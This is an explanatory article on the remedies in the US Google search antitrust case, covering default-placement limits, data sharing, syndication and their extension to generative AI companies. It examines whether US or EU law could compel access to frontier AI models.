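# The US Google search remedies as a precedent for mandated access to frontier AI models

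## The search case and the technologies compared

In the antitrust case *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found on 5 August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear among search results. The court's *Final Judgment* (2025), which Mehta signed on 5 December, now limits the deals by which Google buys its place as the default search engine on phones and browsers. It also requires Google to give competitors some of its data and to license live search results to them.

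The Google search order is relevant to AI because it requires a dominant technology company to supply its competitors, including makers of AI chatbots, with things it built for itself. The order doesn't require anyone to share an AI model, but a similar duty could oblige the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) to let other companies use it. How far the analogy holds depends on exactly what the court ordered and on how search engines and AI models work.

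### How default deals kept competitors small

People usually search from the bar at the top of a browser or the search box on a phone's home screen, rather than by typing a search engine's address. Their queries go to the default search engine that came with the device. Users can change this default, but they rarely do, and many do not know that there is one.

By 2021 Google was paying $26.3 billion a year for that position, almost four times all its other search costs combined, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), which recounts the trial court's findings. Google paid Apple a share of its search ad revenue, $20 billion in 2022, to be the only preset search engine in Apple's Safari browser. Apple asked in 2009 and again in 2012 for the option of setting a different default while keeping the revenue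 share, but Google refused.

Google used two kinds of contract for Android phones. The first let manufacturers license its app store for free if they put Google's search box on the home screen and preinstalled its Chrome browser. The second gave manufacturers and wireless carriers a share of search revenue if they kept rival search services off the phone. They could decline the second contract, but it was worth too much to turn down. About half of all US search queries ran through defaults that Google had secured by contract. Another 20% came through copies of Chrome that users had downloaded themselves, where Google is also the default.

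Competitors lost usage data as well as searches, and search engines use that data to improve. Queries show what people are looking for, and clicks show which results they found worth opening. The engine uses these records to decide which pages to collect, to interpret misspelled queries and to rank results. Better results attract more users, who bring in more ad revenue, which pays for the next round of default deals. An engine with few users has less data to improve its results, so it attracts fewer users and earns less revenue to spend on such deals.

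Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. It trained one of its ranking signals on 13 months of user data. Microsoft's Bing, the second-largest search engine, handles 6% of US queries and would have needed more than 17 years to gather the same amount. Small engines also had the most to gain from extra data, because even a little can noticeably improve their results.

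The deals discouraged investment too. Neeva, a search company founded by a former Google executive, built its own index and could answer 60% of queries without outside help. It closed within four years of launching its search engine, partly because it could not get efficient distribution. Venture capitalists treated search as a "no fly zone". Apple had the capacity to build a search engine, but Google's payments of billions of dollars a year gave it a reason not to.

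This account comes from one side's brief, but the figures are the court's, and the department says that Google does not challenge the findings about the self-reinforcing cycle as clearly erroneous. Google disputes the conclusion drawn from them. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports that Google argues in its appeal papers that Apple and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best experience and would earn them the most ad revenue. On this view, Google won the contracts in open competition. The trial court found no genuine competition for them. It found that partners renewed the contracts without seriously considering an alternative, largely because the earlier deals had left no rival able to make a competitive offer.

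### From the first complaint to the appeal

The federal government and eleven states sued Google on 20 October 2020. A second group of 38 states and other jurisdictions, led by Colorado, sued on 17 December, and the court combined the suits. A ten-week trial led to the 2024 ruling on liability. The court then held three weeks of hearings on how to remedy the violation. On 2 September 2025, Judge Mehta issued the 223-page Remedies opinion, which explains which proposals he accepted and rejected.

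That opinion still had to be turned into a judgment, and the two sides read it so differently that they submitted competing drafts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued the same day as the Final Judgment, settled their disagreements. The judgment took effect 60 days later, on 3 February 2026. It lasts six years from that date unless the court extends it or ends it early.

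| Area | Ordered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and defaults | No exclusive default deals; a one-year limit on default agreements; no tying of Google's app store to its search, browser or AI apps | A full ban on payments for default placement; mandatory screens asking users to choose a search engine |
| Data | Some data about the web pages in Google's index, and some data from users' searches, for certified competitors | Sharing of ads data |
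| Syndication (supplying live results or ads that another company shows to its own users) | Five-year licences for search results and for search text ads | |
| Supervision | A five-person Technical Committee of outside experts, and a compliance officer inside Google | |
| Company structure | | Sale of the Chrome browser |

The court declined to order a sale of Chrome because it found the causal link between the illegal contracts and Google's dominance too weak. It rejected the payment ban because it might harm the phone and browser companies that receive the money, and it refused to make Google share ads data because it saw too little evidence that this would increase competition.

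Google filed a notice of appeal on 16 January 2026 and asked for a pause while the appeal was pending (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026). The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own notices of appeal on 3 February. In May the trial court declined to suspend the data and syndication duties, but according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), Google did not yet have to hand over any data because the details were unsettled.

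The federal cross-appeal concerns only the payment ban; the government no longer seeks the sale of Chrome. The states also want the ban. They argue that without it Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

Google's appeal goes much further. Google denies that general search is a market of its own, separate from specialised services such as travel sites, and that its contracts with browser makers were anticompetitive. The U.S. Department of Justice says Google does not separately defend the Android contracts, and argues that liability should stand on those even if Google wins on browsers. Google also challenges the data-sharing and syndication remedies and their extension to AI companies, which are the parts of the judgment most relevant to any comparison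 with AI models. A reversal on liability would remove the basis for every remedy in the table, while a narrower ruling could remove the duties to share but keep the contract limits.

The two sides jointly asked the appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, to hear argument as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not scheduled argument when the Justice Department filed its final brief on 21 October. Bloomberg Law noted in January that the D.C. Circuit usually decides a case about a year after the notice of appeal. On that timetable, a decision before 2027 is unlikely.

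### Which AI products the judgment covers

Generative AI, which produces new text, images or code, became a serious rival to search engines between the two trials, so the court included it in the remedies. The parties disagreed about how much of it to cover. The plaintiffs proposed covering anything that uses generative AI, which, read literally, would have included features in Gmail or Google Photos that have nothing to do with search. Google offered several narrow terms that could have excluded most of its AI products other than its Gemini chatbot and Google Assistant.

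The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia defined "GenAI Product" using the plaintiffs' wording and a limit from Google's. The term covers any application, service, feature or tool that uses generative AI and has, as one of its main functions, "answering information-seeking prompts" on many subjects, drawing on a broad range of public information. A general chatbot clearly fits this definition, but an image generator does not, and a tool that only writes software probably does not, even if all three use the same model.

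The judgment uses the term to extend the contract limits to Google's own AI products, so that Google cannot, for instance, require a phone maker to preinstall Gemini in order to get its app store. It also treats a company that provides a product of this kind as a "Competitor", which can apply for Google's search data and syndicated results if it plans to compete in or with the search markets. The opinion mentions OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alongside Microsoft and the search company DuckDuckGo. Both provisions help AI companies with search, but neither gives competitors a right to use Gemini or the model behind it.

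### One query and one prompt

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. Programs called crawlers visit web pages and copy them, and the engine organises what they find in a database called the search index. For each page, the index can hold an identifying number, the address, the date of the crawler's last visit and a score for how much the page looks like spam.

When the query arrives, the engine corrects the misspelling "kayack", pulls pages that might be relevant from the index and ranks them. Because the query suggests that the person wants to buy something, the engine also selects ads from companies that have bid on words like these. It returns the results and ads as a page of links in well under a second.

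When a person clicks the third search result, returns after a few seconds, then clicks the fifth and stays there, the search engine records it. Such records are user-side data, which the Final Judgment defines as all data that a search engine can obtain automatically from US users through its interaction with their devices. One visit means little, but thousands like it are evidence that the fifth page should rank higher. A competitor that never received the queries cannot learn this by crawling the web, because the information was never on the web.

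A smaller search company can also skip most of these steps by using syndication. It sends its user's query to Google through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. Google keeps the index on its own servers and returns only the ranked results for that query.

Now suppose the same person puts the question to a chatbot. The model behind it consists of weights, which are a very large set of numbers, and the code that runs them. Developers set the weights by training. The model predicts the next small piece of a text, and software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This is repeated over an enormous quantity of writing. Further training then rewards useful answers. What the model has learned about kayaks is spread across the weights, and nobody can extract it as a separate record the way an engineer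 can extract a page from a search index. But the finished weights are computer files, and anyone who has those files, the code and enough hardware can run the model without its developer.

Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns them into numbers. The model combines these numbers with its weights in a long series of calculations to get a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-word answer takes roughly 400 runs, and a model that works through a problem in writing before it replies may need many thousands.

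Every round takes time on specialised chips. Those chips, their data centres and the power they use are together called compute. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute at the start, and inference takes more for as long as people use the model. A developer that sells access through an API pays for the compute each customer uses and keeps the weights on its own servers, much as Google keeps its index when it syndicates results.

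Chatbots often combine the two routes. If the person asks which racks are in stock today, the model's weights don't contain the answer, because training ended before today. The chatbot can instead send a query to a search engine, add the results to the prompt and answer from those. Engineers call this grounding, and it explains why an AI company with a strong model of its own might still want Google's search results.

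The Final Judgment requires Google to share part of its index, some user-side data, and search results and ads through an API. It does not cover compute, and its clause on user-side data expressly excludes trade secrets such as algorithms and trained language models. A frontier developer also holds user data, sells answers through an API, and controls weights and compute. Which of these can a court order a company to share, and what would happen if it did?

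## The legal grounds an access duty would need

A US court cannot order a company to share something merely because competitors would benefit from it. In the search case, the plaintiffs first had to prove that Google held monopolies and had protected them illegally. Only then could the court choose remedies, and it had to connect each one to the violation. A company that wanted access to a competitor's frontier model would have to build a similar case or persuade a court that refusing access is itself illegal, and if it could do neither, it would need a new law.

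### Monopoly power and exclusionary conduct

The search case rests on Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law of 1890. A company violates Section 2 by gaining or keeping monopoly power through exclusionary conduct, which shuts competitors out. Having a monopoly is not itself illegal, since it can result from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident", as the Supreme Court put it in 1966.

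Monopoly power is the ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing many customers. Whether a company has it depends on what alternatives its customers have, so a court has to define a market, which is the set of products that buyers regard as reasonable substitutes.

Judge Mehta found that Google had this power over general search and over search text ads. His remedies opinion, *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), put Google's share of US queries at 80% in 2009 and 89.2% in 2020, and at nearly 95% on mobile devices. Google's pricing also indicated this power. The opinion recalled that Google had raised the price of text ads in steps, often of 5% to 15%, which advertisers mistook for normal auction fluctuations. Google did this without considering Bing's prices, and it lost few advertisers.

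In its opening appeal brief, Google (2026) argues that the court drew the search market too narrowly. Google earns nothing from 80% of queries. For the other 20%, such as a search for a blender, it competes with Amazon, Expedia and other specialised sites, and its evidence showed that users switch to those sites more often than to Bing. Google relies on a 1964 case in which the Supreme Court put glass and metal containers in one market because they competed for the same uses. Nobody claims that Google has a monopoly in a market that includes specialised sites.

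Any case against an AI developer would begin with an argument over how to define the market. Suppose a developer sells API access to its frontier model to thousands of businesses but refuses a company that makes a competing chatbot. The chatbot company would propose a narrow market, perhaps API access to frontier models. The developer would answer that its customers can also use slightly older models, specialised ones, or models they download and run themselves. The court would then want evidence of what customers do when the developer raises its price or a competitor releases something better. If many of them switch, the developer has no monopoly, however good its model is, and the case fails.

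If the chatbot company proved monopoly power, it would still have to prove exclusionary conduct. PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026) reports that Google's lawyers distinguish between offering consumers a better deal, which is lawful, and taking away their freedom to accept one. They say Google only made better offers to Apple and Mozilla. The trial court examined how the contracts worked in practice and found them exclusive in effect.

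An AI developer could lawfully compete by releasing a stronger model or charging less for it. Paying phone makers to carry no other assistant might be illegal if the developer had a monopoly to protect. It might also be illegal to sell API access only to customers who agree not to use a competitor's model. Courts treat this kind of conditional refusal much like an exclusive contract, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called it "as pernicious as conditional deals committed to writing". A plain refusal to supply a competitor is much harder to challenge.

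### How a violation led to duties to share

After finding a defendant liable, a court usually first orders it to stop the illegal conduct. In the government's case over Microsoft's Windows monopoly, the D.C. Circuit said in 2001 that a remedy should also free the market from that conduct, deny the violator "the fruits of its statutory violation" and leave no practices likely to produce a monopoly in future.

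In Google's case, stopping the conduct meant banning the exclusive deals. Judge Mehta thought a ban alone would change little, because Google would keep the data and revenue advantages the deals had helped give it. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Apple had to pick what was best for its customers, "and today, that is still Google". Mehta therefore ordered Google to share data and syndicate results so that competitors could partly catch up. He extended the contract limits to Gemini so that Google could not repeat its conduct with a new product.

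A court may not use these powers to punish a company, to create as much competition as possible or to help a favoured competitor. In the later stages of the Microsoft litigation, a group of states wanted the company to distribute Java, a programming technology that Microsoft had illegally obstructed. The trial court refused and called the idea "market engineering". An order that made a frontier developer supply one named competitor would face the same objection. The Final Judgment in the Google case avoids this objection by letting any company that meets set criteria apply.

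Google argued that any remedy beyond a ban on the contracts at issue required proof that it would have lost its monopoly without them. Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that test because nobody could reliably meet it. No one can reconstruct how search would have developed over ten years under different contracts, and Google's own expert did not claim to.

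Judge Mehta required stronger evidence of causation for more drastic remedies. To stop the illegal conduct, a court needs only a reasonable inference that the conduct helped to maintain the monopoly. To break up the company, it needs "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection". The evidence against Google supported a strong inference that its contracts had contributed significantly to its monopoly. It also showed that Google had built the best search engine and had foreseen the move to mobile phones, which Microsoft missed. Mehta found this evidence enough to order data sharing but not the sale of Chrome.

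Data sharing also matched the harm. The contracts had sent Google queries that competitors might otherwise have received, and the order gives competitors some of the data from such queries. An AI access remedy would need a similar link to the harm. If a developer with a monopoly had used exclusive deals to capture most users of AI assistants, a court could plausibly order it to share data from those users. To order access to the model as well, the court would need evidence that the model owed much of its lead to those deals, and not only to research and spending on compute.

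The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a non-profit law firm that promotes free enterprise and supports Google in the appeal, doubts that even the order against Google passes this test. The plaintiffs never claimed that Google had broken a duty to deal (a legal obligation to supply another company), but the order imposes several such duties. The illegal contracts blocked competitors' access to browsers and phones, while the remedy gives those competitors access to Google's own assets. The foundation also objects that the court never calculated how much of Google's scale came from the contracts.

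Mehta replied to the last point that no precedent requires the calculation. If one did, a violator could keep its gains by pointing to some lawful reason for its success. He also had a close precedent for ordering a company to share. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order that made Microsoft disclose technical information to competitors, even though withholding it had played no part in the violation. The foundation cites the same decision because the judges refused to order disclosures that would have let rivals "clone" Windows. The decision makes it hard to argue that a court can never order sharing as a remedy, but the D.C. Circuit could still decide that Mehta's order goes too far.

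Under either reading, Google owes these duties because the court found that it broke the law, and only for a limited time. The order doesn't create a general duty to deal. Microsoft also runs a search engine, for example, but the order doesn't require it to share anything from Bing.

### Suing for access directly

The chatbot company might try to avoid this long route by claiming that the refusal itself violates Section 2. But US law presumes that even a monopolist may choose its customers. The Supreme Court has made a few exceptions, in cases with unusual facts.

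One of them involved Otter Tail, a power company that supplied towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When several towns decided to run their own local systems, Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power to them from other suppliers over its lines. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the Court held that this was illegal because the company was using its control of transmission to keep its monopoly over local supply. Otter Tail already carried power for other customers, much as the hypothetical AI developer already sells API access to other businesses. But the towns depended on Otter Tail's lines, while the chatbot company may be able to buy from another developer.

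*Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985) concerned two companies that ran the ski slopes at Aspen, Colorado, and had for years sold a joint pass to all four mountains. The larger company, which owned three of them, ended the arrangement and then refused to sell its competitor lift tickets even at full retail price. The jury could conclude that it gave up these sales only to hurt the smaller company, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the larger company.

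The Washington Legal Foundation reads this case to mean that a monopolist needs only a rational business reason to end a profitable relationship. The AI developer could say that a competitor might train its own model on the answers (many API contracts already forbid customers to build competing models), that it is short of compute, or that it has security concerns. If it had never supplied the chatbot company, there would be no earlier relationship to compare. If it had sold to that company for years and then cut it off while continuing to serve everyone else at the same price, the facts would be much closer to those in Aspen.

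Lower courts developed a broader theory, the essential facilities doctrine. Its standard test has four elements, and a plaintiff has to prove all of them. The test comes from *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), in which a federal appeals court upheld a claim by the long-distance phone company MCI that AT&T had unlawfully denied it connections to local networks.

| Element of the MCI test | The AI developer that refuses API access |
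|---|---|
| A monopolist controls the facility | The claim fails unless the developer has monopoly power in a defined market |
| A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it | Training a frontier model costs a great deal, but several companies have done it, and others can be downloaded |
| The monopolist denies the competitor use of it | An outright refusal meets this element; a prohibitive price might |
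| The monopolist could feasibly provide it | The developer already sells API access, so this is easy to show unless it lacks spare compute |

The chatbot company could easily prove that the developer refused access, and could probably prove that providing it is feasible. It would struggle to show that the developer is a monopolist and that nobody else can build a comparable model.

The Supreme Court has never adopted this doctrine, and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) it declined to recognise or reject it. A 1996 law required Verizon, the main local phone company in New York, to share parts of its network with competitors. A law firm that bought phone service from one of these competitors sued under Section 2, alleging that Verizon had filled competitors' orders slowly or badly. The Court held that this was not an antitrust violation. Verizon had never chosen to share its network, so its conduct,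 unlike the Aspen company's, did not suggest that it was giving up profit to harm a rival.

The justices wanted to keep the exceptions narrow because companies may invest less in building something they have to share, and their competitors may invest less in building their own. Judges would also have to set prices and terms, which they are poorly placed to do. The justices put Aspen Skiing "at or near the outer boundary" of liability under Section 2.

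In 2021 a trial judge, James Boasberg, applied similar reasoning to APIs when he dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's first monopoly complaint against Facebook. He dismissed it mainly because the agency had said too little about Facebook's market share, but he also held that Facebook's general policy of denying API access to competing apps was lawful, even if Facebook was a monopolist. The AI developer is in a similar position, so a direct claim for access looks weak. The chatbot company would do better to look for exclusive contracts or conditional refusals and ask for access as part of the remedy.

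*Trinko* still matters on that route. In the Google case, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cited its warning that judges should not order a company to supply others unless they can justify the duty and oversee it properly. He took the warning as a reason to justify the disputed terms of Google's order in detail, not as a bar to ordering anything.

### How a search order came to cover AI companies

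Google's monopolies were in search and search ads, yet the Final Judgment lets makers of GenAI Products apply for Google's data and syndicated results. No witness at the liability trial had described such products as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. At that hearing, Cue testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because people were turning to chatbots. Asked who could compete with Google to be Safari's default, he named companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity and ruled out the existing search engines.

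The Microsoft case again supplied the legal support. Liability there concerned middleware, programs such as the Netscape browser and Java that ran on several operating systems and could make Windows less important. The trial court's remedy also required Microsoft to disclose information to developers of server software, which had not counted as middleware in the liability trial. The judge asked whether the new technology could function similarly to middleware and had a reasonable chance of weakening Microsoft's hold on the market. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decree.

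Mehta applied the same reasoning to AI. Like search engines, chatbots that consult a search engine can answer questions on a very wide range of subjects. The overlap is only partial, since people also use chatbots to write text and code, and at the time of the hearing did not commonly use them to shop or to find a particular website. But he considered the overlap large enough to make chatbots a nascent threat, meaning a young product that could one day take customers from the monopolist. At the liability stage, he had reached the opposite conclusion about Branch, whose search-related technology did not overlap with web search, according to its chief executive.

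Google accepts part of this. It conceded in the trial court that limits on its distribution deals could extend to Gemini, because an exclusive deal for Gemini would be the same type of conduct as the violation. But it objects to giving AI companies its data and search results. In the appeal brief, as PPC Land reports, Google argues that these companies' products did not exist when it made the contracts at issue and that nobody says it monopolises them. It calls extending the remedy to them "pure prospective regulatory policymaking". It also reads the Microsoft decree more narrowly, arguing that the courts there helped products that resembled the middleware at the centre of the case, whereas nobody found that Google had blocked an AI product that could have helped other search engines compete.

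The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reasoned that the order protects competition in search, so Google's position in AI does not decide the matter. It said that remedies can reach beyond "monopoly products", although it accepted that judges have less freedom when they regulate future conduct. This looks like the better reading of the Microsoft decree, because server software was also a new kind of threat that the liability trial had not examined. Google itself cites competition from chatbots when it argues that the court defined the search market too narrowly. Google's stronger argument is that, in practice, syndicated results could help an AI company make a better chatbot without making the search market more competitive.

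Others think the order does too little. According to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Amicus Brief*, Google is already using default payments and its search index to entrench itself in generative AI. PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy over 21 AI model share* describes a second brief, which criticizes Mehta's suggestion that AI might change the search market.

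Even on the broadest reading, the order restrains a search monopolist that has moved into AI and imposes no duties on AI developers without a monopoly. OpenAI and Anthropic may apply for benefits under the order, but it gives nobody a right to access their models.

Mehta has not relaxed the rules of liability for AI either. Singh (2026) notes in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* that Mehta dismissed three lawsuits that year over Google's unpaid use of publishers' content for AI. Singh thinks a case built on Google's power as a buyer of content could still succeed, because Mehta rejected only the theories these plaintiffs put forward. Like the chatbot company, the next plaintiff would have to say exactly what the violation is.

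### Whether any AI developer has a monopoly

In the Remedies opinion, Mehta recorded OpenAI's own estimate that it held about 85% of the US chatbot market in December 2024, against 7% for Gemini and 3% for Anthropic's Claude. That share looks like evidence of a monopoly, but Mehta called the field "highly competitive" because new companies kept entering, investors were supplying plenty of capital and the lead in quality kept changing. Google's estimates for March 2025 also suggest a lower share, with ChatGPT handling 1.2 billion of about 1.7 billion daily queries across the six chatbots listed, or roughly 70%. These figures are old for such a young market, and they cover chatbots, not the sale of API access to businesses.

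The leading models are now very close in capability. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, had set a new record on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). A business that one of these companies turned away could go to the other without accepting a much weaker model.

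A company denied access to a closed model could also use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. This weakens any claim that a frontier model is an essential facility, because a company with enough compute can run an open-weight model on its own hardware.

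Benchmark scores do not determine what counts as a market, because a three-month lag may be long for a company that sells coding tools, and some customers will not use a Chinese model. A developer could be far ahead in one field and have power over the customers who need its model there, but a plaintiff would have to prove that the field is a separate market. For frontier models in general, the evidence as of late 2026 points to close competition rather than a monopoly.

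Customers can be stuck with a supplier even when the market has several. A business may have written hundreds of prompts for one model, paid for a customised version and tested its whole product with it. A different model with the same benchmark scores could behave differently enough to break the product. Once switching is difficult or expensive enough, the developer can raise its price or worsen its terms, even while it competes hard for new customers.

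In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), independent repair companies sued Kodak after it stopped selling them parts for its photocopiers. Kodak faced competition in selling photocopiers, but people who owned its machines needed its parts. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to go to trial because owners might pay more for repairs rather than bear the cost of replacing a copier. Lower courts have since read the case narrowly and tend to ask whether the seller changed its policy after customers had committed to its product. A developer that cut off long-standing API customers would fit that pattern better than one whose terms had always excluded competitors. The ruling does little for a new competitor that was never a customer.

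Several developers might also refuse access to the same company. If they agreed to refuse, the company could sue under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements between businesses. If each developer decided alone, the company would face another difficulty, because US courts have generally declined to combine separate companies' market shares and treat them as a single monopolist.

### Duties that follow from designation

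Lawmakers can impose a duty to share without waiting for a violation. Congress imposed one on Verizon and other local phone companies in 1996. Google quotes the Supreme Court, which called such laws "much more ambitious than the antitrust laws" because they aim to end monopolies, not just prevent unlawful ones.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which became law in 2022, imposes a list of obligations on large companies designated as gatekeepers, whether or not they have harmed competition. The European Commission designates a company for one or more of ten kinds of service, including search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants. A company is presumed to qualify if it has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and if the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission can also designate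 a company below those thresholds after an investigation.

The European Commission designated Google as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act in 2023, for Android, search and six other services. Among other things, Google must let other companies use, free of charge, the same operating-system features that its own services use. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to open Android features to competing AI services, and a separate order covers search data. The Commission did not have to prove that Google had monopolised AI or shut anyone out. The Android order lets competing assistants use Android features but gives their makers no right to the model behind Gemini.

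The European disputes over WhatsApp also concern access for AI companies, but they are based on competition law. In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed the app's business terms to exclude companies whose main product is an AI chatbot, while keeping its own assistant in the app. In December the Italian competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms during its investigation. The European Commission opened a case the same month and told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to impose interim measures too. In March Meta offered to let competing chatbots back in for a year if they paid a fee.

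Both authorities relied on the EU ban on abuse of a dominant position, the rough equivalent of Section 2, so they would have to establish dominance and abuse before a final ruling against Meta. An interim order requires less proof. The chatbot makers in this dispute already have models and want Meta to give them a way to reach users.

EU competition law is also more favourable than *Trinko* to a company that asks for access. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a dispute over Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to admit an Italian app for finding electric-car charging points. The court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, its refusal to admit an app can be an abuse even if the app could survive without the platform. An API that a frontier developer sells to thousands of businesses resembles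 such a platform. The developer would still need enough market power to be dominant.

The Commission probably could not avoid that question by designating a model API under the Digital Markets Act unless EU lawmakers amended the act to create an access duty. The act has no category for AI models, but it covers virtual assistants, search engines and cloud computing services. A chatbot might count as either of the first two, and an API might count as the third. The largest developers could meet the size thresholds. OpenAI, for example, reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. Designation as a search engine would bring a duty to share search data, and designation as a cloud service would bring duties to let customers leave with their data, but neither would oblige a developer to sell its model's answers to a competitor.

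The closest US proposal to an access duty is the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved in January 2022. The bill would have barred designated very large online platforms from unfairly restricting other businesses' access to features that the platforms' own products use. Its sponsors had app stores, marketplaces and search engines in mind. The full Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended a year later. Even if the bill had passed, it would have applied to a frontier developer only if the developer's service met the definition of a platform and had at least 50 million monthly users or 100,000 business users in the United States.

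## Limits on default placement and bundling

The Final Judgment deals first with the conduct that broke the law. Section III restricts the contracts through which Google gets its products onto phones and into browsers. These rules stop Google from attaching certain conditions to its payments and licences, but don't require it to hand over any technology.

### One phone maker's choices

Suppose a company sells two Android phones in the United States, a cheap one and an expensive one. It needs Google Play, Google's app store, because few people would buy an Android phone without it. It also wants to earn money from each phone's access points, which are the places where a user can start a search or open an assistant. These include the home-screen search box, the browser and the assistant button.

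Under the old contracts, a phone maker that wanted a free licence for Google Play also had to take Google's search box and Chrome. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia now forbids Google from making a licence for Play, or any other Google app, conditional on the phone maker taking Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or Gemini. A phone maker could therefore ship a phone with Google Play, Google Maps and another company's assistant. Google may still deliver several apps in one software package if the phone maker can switch off the ones it declined.

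Google had asked for a looser rule for its AI products. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in December, Google's draft would have let it require companies that licensed Maps or YouTube to carry Gemini too. Judge Mehta refused and held Gemini to the same terms as search.

Google may also keep paying for placement. Suppose it offers a phone maker $5 a phone for the search box, $2 for Chrome and $3 for the assistant button (the amounts are invented). Each offer must now be independent of the others, so if the phone maker gives the assistant button on its cheap model to OpenAI, it loses only $3 on each of those phones. It still gets $7 on each of them and $10 on each phone of the expensive model. Under the judgment, every handset is a separate device, even two of the same model, so the phone maker could also vary the defaults within one model. Google also can't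 make a payment or a licence conditional on the phone maker keeping competing search services, browsers or AI products off its phones.

Google had already signed a contract of this kind with Samsung on 19 April 2025, days before the remedies hearing began. PPC Land reports that Google paid Samsung separately for each access point and each device, including phones that people already owned.

Every placement deal must also end within a year of signing. Google had proposed longer contracts that partners could leave once a year without a fee. The plaintiffs objected that Google could make leaving unattractive, for instance by raising its payments each year. Mehta chose the fixed end date so that partners would have to negotiate again and competitors would know when to bid. A fixed end date is also easier to enforce, because nobody has to work out whether partners were really free to leave.

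The rules don't cover laptops that run Google's ChromeOS, because Chrome is part of how that system works. Google can also keep its own search engine as the default in Chrome, since Mehta refused to ban the company from favouring its own products. He also rejected a general ban on "any exclusive contract" because an injunction has to describe what it forbids. If Google invents a form of exclusivity that Section III doesn't list, the plaintiffs will have to go back to court.

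### Browsers and Apple

Android phone makers license Google's apps, but Apple builds Google's search engine into its own features, so it needed a separate clause. Google may pay to be the default in Safari, Safari's private browsing mode, Siri or Spotlight, the search tool built into Apple's devices. Its payment for one feature on one device can't depend on Apple's choice of default for any other feature or device. For example, Apple could keep Google in Safari, pick another search engine for private browsing and lose only the payment for private browsing. The deals expire after a year and must expressly allow Apple to promote competing search services and AI products. Makers of other browsers get the same terms.

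The plaintiffs first drafted a much weaker clause for Apple because they had read the Remedies opinion as letting Google buy the standard Safari default on every US iPhone in one deal. At a hearing in October 2025, Mehta told them he wanted no difference between Apple and Android. Their lawyer called this "welcome news", and they rewrote the clause.

Google objected that choosing a default device by device makes no sense for a browser. Mehta accepted that a company such as Mozilla, which makes a browser but no phones, may not currently be able to choose defaults that way. However, Samsung makes both, and other companies might follow.

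### Why Google may still pay

Mehta refused the plaintiffs' full payment ban mainly to protect the companies that receive the money. Phone makers, carriers and browser developers would earn less and might spend less on new products. Phones and browsers might also get worse or more expensive in the short term. In a critique of the ruling for the Harvard Kennedy School, Kimmelman adds that Mehta feared Google would save billions of dollars if most users stayed with it even without the payments.

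Mehta rejected a ban only for now. The U.S. Department of Justice quotes him as writing that a ban "could bring about a much-needed thaw" and that the other remedies might be less effective without it. The two sides disagree about what would let him reconsider. Google says circumstances would first have to change, while the plaintiffs say the judgment's failure to restore competition would be enough.

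On appeal, the department argues that Mehta weighed these harms too early. It relies on a 1961 Supreme Court case about the chemical company du Pont, which had illegally acquired a large block of General Motors stock. The trial judge let du Pont keep the shares without their voting rights, because a forced sale would have hurt innocent shareholders, but the Supreme Court ordered the sale. The department reads the case to mean that a judge in a government antitrust case must first decide which remedies would restore competition, and may consider harm to others only when choosing among those remedies.

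The Justice Department says that Mehta never decided whether competition could recover without a ban on Google's payments. He had found that the payments gave Apple a reason not to build a search engine, yet the judgment allows the payments to continue. It also lets Google keep the extra revenue from the illegal contracts. Mehta had relied on a 2010 decision in which an appeals court weighed a remedy's benefit to competition against the hardship it would cause. The department responds that private plaintiffs brought that case and that the government is entitled to broader relief.

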